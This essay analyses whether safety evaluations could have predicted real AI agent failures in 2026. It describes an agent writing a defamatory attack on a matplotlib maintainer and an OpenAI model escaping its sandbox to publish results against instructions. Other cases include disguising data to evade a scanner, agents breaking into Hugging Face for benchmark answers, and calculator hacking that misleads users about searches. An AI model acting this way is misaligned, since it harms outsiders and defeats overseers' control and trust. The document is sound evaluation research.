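Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He described what happened to him in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). On 10 February he closed a contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. The contribution was a minor speed improvement that Shambaugh had set aside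 for newcomers to learn on, and he had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent doing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

The agent replied under the closed contribution with a link to its own blog, where it had posted an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy and had searched the web for personal information about him. The agent presented invented details as fact and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable".

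Other maintainers objected, and on the Wednesday the agent posted an apology, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). It kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then had to retract a story about the affair because it included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

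### How far the agent acted alone

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The Shamblog reproduces the statement, in which the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

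The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up, though one line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

The agent's personality came from SOUL.md, one of the instruction files that OpenClaw agents can rewrite. The operator's version began with a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, to call things out, and not to "stand down" or let people or other AIs intimidate it. The agent was also not to be an asshole or leak private information, but everything else was allowed. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added, so the agent may have added it. Shambaugh had already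 guessed part of this in his second post, where he imagined an operator who described the agent as a scientific coding specialist and left in OpenClaw's default advice to have opinions and be resourceful.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it. He has better evidence that software wrote the article than that nobody asked for it. The Shamblog's analysis of the account's activity shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. That makes a human author unlikely, but an operator could have sent a single message at any time. The agent also commented that its operator did not tell it to stop arguing until after the incident. Shambaugh gives this little weight because the agent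 said in the same discussion that it had deployed itself.

The only remaining evidence is the account of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Willison (2026) thought the article looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but pointed out that the agent's owner could easily have told it to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

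Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since easy, untraceable harassment is bad whoever starts it. But Anthropic's blackmail study is a relevant comparison only if the agent chose the attack itself. If the operator asked for the attack, the model failed by carrying out a harmful request, and the obvious earlier tests would be those that measure how often models refuse requests to write abuse.

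### A secret threat and a public attack

Supposing that it did, the two cases compare as follows.

| | Blackmail tests, 2025 | Matplotlib incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person under pressure | Someone at the company using the model | An outside volunteer |
| What the agent stood to lose | Its place in the company, its goal, or both | One minor code change |
| Kind of pressure | A private threat to reveal a secret | A public article, with no threat beforehand |
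| Material | A true secret, within the fiction | Public records and inventions |
| Other options | Almost none, by design | Many |
| Instructions | A harmless goal | A coding job, a blog to fill and a combative personality |
| Real victim | None | Shambaugh |

In both the attack and the blackmail tests, an agent looked for information about a person who was blocking its task and used it against them. Shambaugh compared the attack to Anthropic's tests in his first post. He also asked what an agent could have made him do if it had found something truly damaging.

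But blackmail works only while the damaging information is unpublished. The agent published everything at once, and most of it was abuse, so a scorer looking for threats would have found none. The tests also involved a different kind of victim. *Agentic Misalignment* has "insider threats" in its subtitle, and, as *I must delete the evidence* (2026) observes, its experiments test whether agents will harm company representatives who are defending the company's legitimate interests. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, was trying to get code accepted, as its operator had asked, and the person it harmed was an outsider.

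The number of options matters most. The researchers expected an agent with more alternatives to be more likely to take one of them. MJ Rathbun could have appealed the decision, found a human sponsor for its code, or moved on to another project where it was already submitting fixes. It attacked Shambaugh anyway, over a minor change. Taken at face value, the study and its caveats gave less reason to expect this than to expect blackmail from a cornered agent.

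The instructions suggest a different explanation. A model told that it is a god, that it must not back down and that it should blog about its dealings with maintainers may write an angry post simply because such a character would. In that case, the conflict with Shambaugh gave the post its subject, but the personality file was the main cause of the attack. A tester could check this by repeating the rejection with and without the combative lines in the file.

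For this failure, the study was a general warning, though a much better one than "agents may take harmful actions". It showed cornered agents resorting to blackmail in the lab, and a public attack by an agent with plenty of alternatives is a different behaviour. Anthropic's response to the study supports this reading. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company changed its training, partly by adding stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress, and that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing anyone in these tests. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, four months before the incident. So at least one developer had taken the warning seriously and was running the test, but a perfect score did not show whether a model would write a vicious article about a stranger.

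### Contrived before, obvious after

Under Shambaugh's third post, a reader described the agent's conduct as bad behaviour without any fences and added, "OF COURSE IT WAS GOING TO DO THAT!" The Register was calmer and called blackmail a "known risk" that model makers try to prevent. There is no sign that either had dismissed the 2025 tests. But a critic could easily have called the blackmail study unrealistic in June 2025, because no real agent would meet such a situation, and now cite it as proof that anyone could have seen the matplotlib attack coming. Such a critic would be using the same experiment in both arguments, but changing how closely a real event must resemble it.

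Someone judging the study fairly would have to fix that standard before looking at the incident. In July 2025, a reader could have taken it to predict any of these:

- A real agent will threaten to reveal a secret to stop people from replacing it.
- A real agent will, without instructions, use what it can find out about a person to make them reverse a decision that blocks its task.
- Agents will sometimes harm people in pursuit of a goal.

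The matplotlib incident did not bear out the narrow prediction about replacement. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, it did bear out the middle one, about reversing a decision. The last prediction is a general warning that almost any harmful agent would bear out. The middle one would count as a specific written prediction if somebody had published it in July 2025. Anthropic's researchers came close, but they asked what agents would do when they met obstacles instead of making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

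A critic has to interpret the blackmail study the same way before and after the attack on Shambaugh. If the study was really about agents putting pressure on people in their way, and the affair and the planned replacement were incidental details, then the artificial plot was a poor reason to dismiss it in 2025. If those details were essential, then the attack was a different kind of event and the study did not make it obvious.

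The critic can reasonably reply that doubting one contrived test is consistent with wanting better ones. Someone could have said in 2025 that a forced choice between failure and blackmail was uninformative, and that Anthropic should instead give agents ordinary setbacks, many options and the kind of instructions that real users write. A rejected code contribution would have fitted that description well. That person could consistently say in 2026 that a proper test might have caught the problem. But the support for this claim is the request for a better test, so the critic has to show when that request was made. The blackmail study can't be used as support instead, since the critic considers it the wrong test.

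More realistic tests would also have been hard to learn from, because realism makes bad behaviour rarer. Shambaugh writes that people have put this kind of agent software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Suppose that 100,000 agents each meet one serious setback and that one in 10,000 responds by attacking somebody (a made-up rate). There would be about ten attacks, but a tester who ran a realistic scenario 300 times would have only a 3 percent chance of seeing one. Contrived scenarios raise the rate enough for a small test to detect the behaviour, but the rate they measure can't be applied to real use. With so many agents running, a single incident also doesn't refute people who thought such behaviour very unlikely in any one deployment. In November 2026 Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents,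 and he gave Shambaugh's case as his only one, so either there had been few others or nobody was counting them.

The artificial plot may also have mattered less than the sceptics thought because real users' instructions to agents can read like fiction too. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that in 2026 Anthropic linked its models' blackmail to internet stories about evil AI. If a model threatens an engineer because the scenario reads like the start of such a story, the test seems artificial. But a file that tells an agent it is a god and must never stand down also reads like the start of a story, and a real user ran an agent on that file for days.

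## OpenAI's long-running model and the evaluations that missed its behaviour

Outsiders had to piece together the attack on Shambaugh from public posts and an anonymous statement. OpenAI had much better records when one of its models misbehaved in 2026, because the incidents happened inside the company and under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again.

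### Results meant for Slack

The main example began with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI gave the task to its model as an internal evaluation, with instructions to post the results only to Slack. The model found a significant improvement to the training method. The contest asks entrants to submit their work to a public GitHub repository, and the model followed that instruction instead of OpenAI's. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission.

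OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest, so the leak from OpenAI's evaluation also helped a model in another company's evaluation.

In a second case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised what it was sending and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

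The speedrun episode is a borderline field failure because it started as a controlled evaluation but reached a real service, and real people used the result.

### A test that earlier models would have passed

Critics have a stronger argument here than in most of the other cases, because a controlled task did elicit the failure. OpenAI was already running that task, so nobody had to imagine a scenario in which a model might break out of its sandbox to publish a result, and finding one took almost no effort.

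However, OpenAI was running the speedrun to measure capability. The contest counts training steps, and the model did very well by that measure. If somebody had included the speedrun in the safety checks before internal use began, and had read the log for breaches of instructions, they could have found the same behaviour then. Nobody seems to have decided to treat the capability test as a safety test too.

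The test would also have produced a different result a little earlier. OpenAI reports that previous, less persistent models gave up on the GitHub submission. A tester who ran the speedrun on each new model and checked whether anything had left the sandbox would have seen those models pass, and might reasonably have dropped the check as a waste of money. The models would have passed partly because of their limitations, much as the AI Village's organisers had relied on their agents being unable to find real email addresses.

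Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the earlier models' behaviour was already a warning. He wrote that it is unacceptable for a model to look for a way out of its sandbox, even if it fails to find one, and that its developer should then know what to expect from a more capable successor.

This depends on what the earlier models did, which OpenAI describes in two ways. In one passage, previous models that hit such a limit "would simply stop and return to the user". In the speedrun passage, they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which suggests that at least some of them had looked. If they had searched and failed, a tester who scored attempts as well as successful escapes could have anticipated the problem, but there was little to worry about in their logs if they had simply stopped.

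Scoring attempts would also have made a test easier to build, because the sandbox would not need a real security hole. The test would still have to run long enough for the model to try something forbidden. This model took an hour to find its way out, and some of the work OpenAI has in mind for such models lasts days or weeks, so a short test suited to a chatbot could end too soon.

OpenAI's staff had apparently considered the risk that the model would post outside Slack, since they had told it to post *only* there and had put it in a sandbox that blocked outside access. They do not seem to have expected a model to ignore the instruction and then spend an hour getting around the sandbox for a minor part of its task.

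### Earlier reports of models working around their tests

OpenAI had published a related failure in September 2024, although it calls these failures "novel". Its *o1 system card*, a safety report on its first reasoning models, describes a hacking exercise in which o1-preview had to break into a program running on another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a bug in the test infrastructure, so the exercise was impossible as designed. The model searched the network and found a control interface that someone had left exposed by mistake. It tried to repair the broken program, failed, and then used the interface to start an altered copy that printed the hidden text.

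OpenAI considered this benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected. It added that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. Here the model had met an obstacle, gained access to more of the system than its task required, and used that access to finish the task.

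The speedrun model did much the same, but its task had nothing to do with hacking, and it broke an explicit instruction about where to publish. The 2024 exercise asked the model to hack, so probing the network was close to what the testers wanted. OpenAI describes no instruction that the model disobeyed in that exercise, and says its real security barriers held. The system card therefore reports an earlier lab case of a model working around a broken test, but gives only a general warning about models breaking out of a sandbox against instructions.

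Closer material came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For this report, METR collected cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them. Eighteen come from METR's own capability evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

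METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes breaking out of sandboxes and bypassing safeguards as examples of overreach. It also reports that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

This is a good match for the speedrun. No METR case involved Slack, GitHub and a training contest, but if a match required those details, every failure would count as novel. Both the kind of behaviour and the kind of situation that tends to produce it were known. Anyone planning safety tests for a more persistent model in late May 2026 had good reason to give it a hard task in a sandbox, let it run for hours and read the log.

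It is less clear whether OpenAI could have used this warning in time, because the company does not say when the model made its GitHub submission. METR's public report may have come after the submission. But OpenAI took part in the assessment, and METR prepared a private report for each participant, so the company may have known of some findings sooner.

METR found its 18 cases in runs meant to measure capability; the catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Evaluators have a practical reason to look for cheating in capability runs, as METR (2026) illustrates in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but passed 270 hours if cheating counted as success, far beyond what METR's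 tasks can reliably measure.

The speedrun improvement was real, and the unauthorised GitHub submission did not distort the score in this way. A tester who cared only about the score had no reason to check where the model had posted it.

Other tests from mid-2026 show that overreach can be measured before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding tasks, although the rates remained low. OpenAI had probably paused its long-running model before the card came out on 26 June, since by 20 July it had been restoring access for several weeks. The incidents may therefore have influenced these tests, so the tests are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have found without the incidents.

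### Tests built from the incidents

After the pause, OpenAI used the failures it had observed to build adversarial evaluations designed to provoke the same kinds of behaviour. It reports that better performance on these evaluations "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". If so, they are more useful than a test that merely recreated one GitHub submission, which a model could easily have passed without becoming any safer elsewhere.

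They are still reproductions, made when OpenAI already knew what its model had done and could decide which instructions, obstacles and running times to include.

The evidence for the improvement is also weak. OpenAI gives no failure rates from before and after, and it made several changes at once, training the model to remember instructions better over long runs, giving users more control, and adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Any of these could have made real use safer. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access, but it does not say how many sessions that covers.

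Mowshowitz doubts that forgetfulness was the main problem and thinks the model was putting its goal ahead of its instructions. The scanner case supports him, because the model described the restriction while working around it. In the Slack case, the model may have lost track of the instruction over a long run, as Yue's agent may have done, or it may have remembered the instruction and carried on regardless. Training for better memory would help only with forgetting, and a test that records only whether the model posted to GitHub would not show whether it forgot.

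OpenAI tested the new monitor separately by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards switched on. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but again gives no figures. OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without misbehaviour might therefore mean only that the model happened to act differently that time. The same problem would affect any evaluation based on a past incident that relied on a single run.

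OpenAI judged every action that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Mowshowitz found these incidents less reassuring than OpenAI did. If the ratings depended on the actual damage, they are open to outcome bias, since a command that fails by luck is as much evidence about the model as one that works.

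There is also a risk in using such evaluations to improve a model. In its June evaluation, METR argued that OpenAI's ability to detect fairly overt misbehaviour was reassuring, but that a sharp drop in later models could be a bad sign, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve that post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

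### The case for staged release

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should release a model in stages, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. The general point is hard to dispute, but it does not show that a reasonable set of evaluations would have missed this behaviour. OpenAI's own o1 report and METR's catalogue suggest that a good set might have caught it. The conclusion is also convenient for OpenAI, which already releases models this way and benefits if people see the failures it finds as an expected part of the process.

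OpenAI's report made its sandbox look weak and its earlier tests look incomplete, so publishing it was not purely self-serving. According to Mowshowitz, the company kept the report off its official social media account because it worried that people would see it as hype. He praised the pause and the candour, but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". Staged release can work, he argued, if the developer uses each incident to find the underlying problem.

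OpenAI was less willing to call a second incident unforeseeable. In July 2026 its models were attempting ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, one day after its account of the long-running model, and said it had deliberately left the new deployment safeguards off for this evaluation.

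OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. "With the benefit of hindsight", the company wrote, some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. That judgement rests on more than hindsight, because staff had seen the behaviour itself six weeks before the break-in. The o1 report is also a closer precedent here than for the speedrun. It had linked such workarounds to tasks that were impossible because of bugs, and 93 percent of the ExploitGym tasks that the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

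OpenAI adds that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running on these evaluations. During the investigation, OpenAI also used what it learned to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the old logs is another reproduction after the fact, and the monitor OpenAI had in early July might have done worse.

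## Calculator hacking: a forecast checked against real use

OpenAI gave no failure rates for its long-running model, so outsiders can't tell how well its new tests predicted anything. For its ChatGPT models, it has published both failure rates and forecasts that its researchers made before looking at the outcome. This work centres on a minor failure that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who asked what a loan would cost, for instance, might believe the model had looked something up when it had only typed a multiplication into the search tool.

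Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model "learned to invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what its training rewards instead of what the training was meant to encourage. Presumably the training rewarded using the search tool whether or not the search helped.

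This case comes closer than the others to measuring how strong the objection is, because OpenAI built a controlled evaluation that doesn't require anyone to think of the failure first. However, a chatbot with a browser is barely an agent, and arithmetic done in the wrong tool probably harmed few users much.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation:

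1. Researchers sample recent conversations with a model already in use. They take them only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and remove identifying details.
2. They delete the model's last reply from each conversation and have the new model, the candidate for release, write a replacement.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
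4. Language models acting as graders count the replies that fall into each known category of misbehaviour. These counts become forecasts of how often the candidate will misbehave after release.
5. Once the candidate is in use, the researchers apply the same measurements to its real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders tracked 20 categories, of which eleven covered forbidden or sensitive content, such as harassment, and nine covered signs of misalignment, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned.

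In most controlled evaluations, a tester has to decide which situations to try. Here earlier users have already supplied hundreds of thousands of situations, and a developer can cover more of them by paying for more computing time. That reduces the work of finding failures, at least those that ordinary conversations provoke.

The replays also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, the model labelled as evaluations 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the replays, and almost all of those from conventional test sets. Conventional tests are often recognisable by their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py.

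### How blind the forecasts were

OpenAI's researchers studied GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they wrote their forecasts down first, although this took two attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, included a pilot version. It estimated, for example, that 99.9534 percent of the model's replies would not break the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. On 6 March the researchers registered forecasts for all 20 categories, along with the tests they would use to judge them. (They describe this as before the release. But they measured real use from 12 March, seven days after release by their own account, so the model must have come out on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain this, and the forecasts still came before any of the conversations used to check them.)

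The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks. The researchers call these forecasts outcome-blinded and report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The categories, measurement period and statistical tests stayed the same.

This is much better than deciding afterwards what a test would have shown. It is still weaker than a forecast made before release, because it depends on the team's account of what they had seen. OpenAI employees could also have formed an impression of how GPT-5.4 was behaving without opening the data.

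After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures they compared their method with. Both corrections made the method look worse, which is some reassurance that they weren't correcting selectively.

### Two comparisons

A forecast of a rare behaviour is hard to judge on its own, so the researchers compared theirs with two that took less work. One was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used OpenAI's challenging prompts, a set of deliberately difficult cases that the company already ran before each release. To turn scores on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the scores and real rates of three earlier models. They could do this for only nine categories, all forbidden content.

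The team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If *K* of *N* sampled replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. The formula heavily penalises a forecaster who calls something almost impossible when it then happens fairly often. To see whether an advantage could be luck, the researchers took the difference in scores for each category and reversed its sign in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations. In the final analysis, 24 of them favoured deployment simulation at least as much as the real result did, which gives a *p*-value of 24/512, or 0.0469.

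| Version of the forecasts | *p*-value against "no change" | *p*-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts were the only ones registered before the measured conversations took place, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The revised forecasts beat the challenging prompts, but the final p-value of 0.047 is only just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation, because they made the last correction after seeing the outcomes.

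The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline for comparison. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that error rates on them do not represent average use, and fitting a line through three points is an unreliable way to convert them into rates for real use. For help with non-violent crimes, this method forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

Assuming no change worked surprisingly well. Deployment simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its misses were large. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models.

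Developers mainly want to know about the larger changes, and the simulation did much better on those. Where a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 percent) for the challenging prompts. The Decoder reported these percentages alongside the figure of 20 categories, but they cover only the nine categories that allow a comparison. Only four of the 13 predictions concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine in retrospect. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the prompts could not predict a direction.

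### The forecast for calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is not among those nine categories. The figures below show how the April forecast for it turned out, alongside some others, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
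| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Helping with violent crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Calculator hacking tripled. The forecast had implied it would nearly disappear and was too low by a factor of about 21. Lying about tools also tripled, and the forecast for that was almost exact. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its models and categories, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

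The researchers found that their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve users. Calculator hacking depends on how the browser tool is set up, so the different software may explain the error in its forecast. It does not explain why the forecast for lying about tools was so good.

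This miss is a problem for the objection, because the critic tends to assume that the only hard part of testing is knowing which failure to look for. By March 2026 OpenAI knew about calculator hacking and had both a grader to detect it and a large supply of real conversations, but the controlled evaluation still wrongly suggested that the behaviour was disappearing.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI concluded from its pilot estimates that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". Calculator hacking then tripled to about one reply in 2,800. OpenAI's conclusion is defensible because the deception is so mild, though someone who minds it more might call the increase very significant.

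### Nothing new in GPT-5.4

The researchers also registered a forecast about failures they had not thought of. They predicted that any new type of misalignment would appear in at most about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. The audit of some 700,000 real conversations found no new types, which is consistent with the prediction.

The researchers set the threshold by assuming that there would be at most ten new types and that the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. A type at the threshold would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such types, the total risk of missing one through bad luck in sampling is 5 percent.

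The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the audit would have caught a new kind of misbehaviour. An audit that had overlooked one 500 times would also have reported nothing. Researchers could test the assumption by planting invented misbehaviours in the sample and counting how many the audit finds.

### Would the audit have caught it in 2025?

OpenAI says in one passage about GPT-5.1 that deployment simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", and in another that its audit "would have surfaced" it. Only the second claim can be right, because the study of GPT-5.1 was retrospective. In the terms used for the other cases, it is a reproduction after the fact.

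Calculator hacking is an unusually good case because nobody wrote a scenario to provoke the behaviour. But hindsight could still have influenced the audit. OpenAI's announcement does not include the instructions given to the auditing model, and if they listed tool misuse as an example, that would have been a large hint. OpenAI also did not say how many other suspicious patterns the audit raised. Somebody would surely have investigated every pattern on a list of four, but might never have reached calculator hacking on a list of 400.

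It is also unclear how the researchers decided that a finding matched. If the audit reported "unnecessary use of the browser", someone who already knew about calculator hacking would recognise the behaviour, but someone who didn't might dismiss it as inefficiency.

Even so, the claim is probably true, because the behaviour was common. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of the four models. The rate was therefore above 322 cases per 100,000, the rate at which GPT-5.4 invented facts. A person reading 1,000 randomly chosen replies would have had at least a 96 percent chance of seeing an example. They would have needed to see the tool calls as well as the answers, since the answer to a multiplication can be correct even when the model has misled the user about how it got it. A grader that compared what the model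 did with what it told the user would have had a good chance of flagging the behaviour.

So a tester who knew nothing of calculator hacking could very likely have found it with modest effort, if they were reading ordinary conversations. The researchers are more cautious. They call this limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

A/B testing before release was also available as a simpler check. In these tests, some users receive the new model while others keep the old one, and monitors read the model's reasoning in large samples of the conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, reports deception in 1.6 percent of that model's traffic in such tests, significantly less than for GPT-5.1. The same procedure would probably have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but it is a small field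 trial, since the model might mislead real users.

### Conversations older than the failure

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in its real use.

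The people who wrote those messages could not have known about a flaw in a model that appeared at least 18 months later, and nobody selected the messages for provoking it, so hindsight did not affect the inputs. The scoring still depended on hindsight, because calculator hacking was one of the 19 categories on the grader's list. The experiment shows that ordinary old conversations were enough to bring out the failure, but not whether a grader without that category would have flagged it.

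In a sample of 100,000 replies, a behaviour that occurs three times per 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates measured on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those measured on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good, given that two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

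Sheahan and Carroll class six categories, including calculator hacking, as the behaviours most closely connected with agents. The errors for these six were about 37 times larger than those for the remaining categories, so the good match for calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was not typical of its group.

Sheahan and Carroll also had a judge model rate 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model would act under pressure. But they suggest that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect everyday faults, such as agreeing too readily. In that case, the correlation would be weak evidence that either method could predict something like the attack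 on Scott Shambaugh.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat is easy because the new reply depends on little beyond the earlier text. An agent's next step may also depend on files, websites and earlier commands, and a single coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding all of that exactly is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

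OpenAI's answer was to have another model play the tools, as ToolEmu had done in 2023, but with much more to go on. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part with GPT-5.5. The model playing the tools could consult:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could actually run commands;
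- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only connections to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers asked a judge model to tell a real ending from a simulated one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation lacked these resources and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judge was itself a version of GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still spot differences. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words.

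For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misalignment in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown. OpenAI had also estimated GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT from conversations with GPT-5.4, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that later changes to the simulation made a fair comparison with real use infeasible. A team that keeps improving its method will tend to have this problem, because each improvement leaves the previous forecasts without comparable results to check them against. Saving the old graders and software would avoid it.

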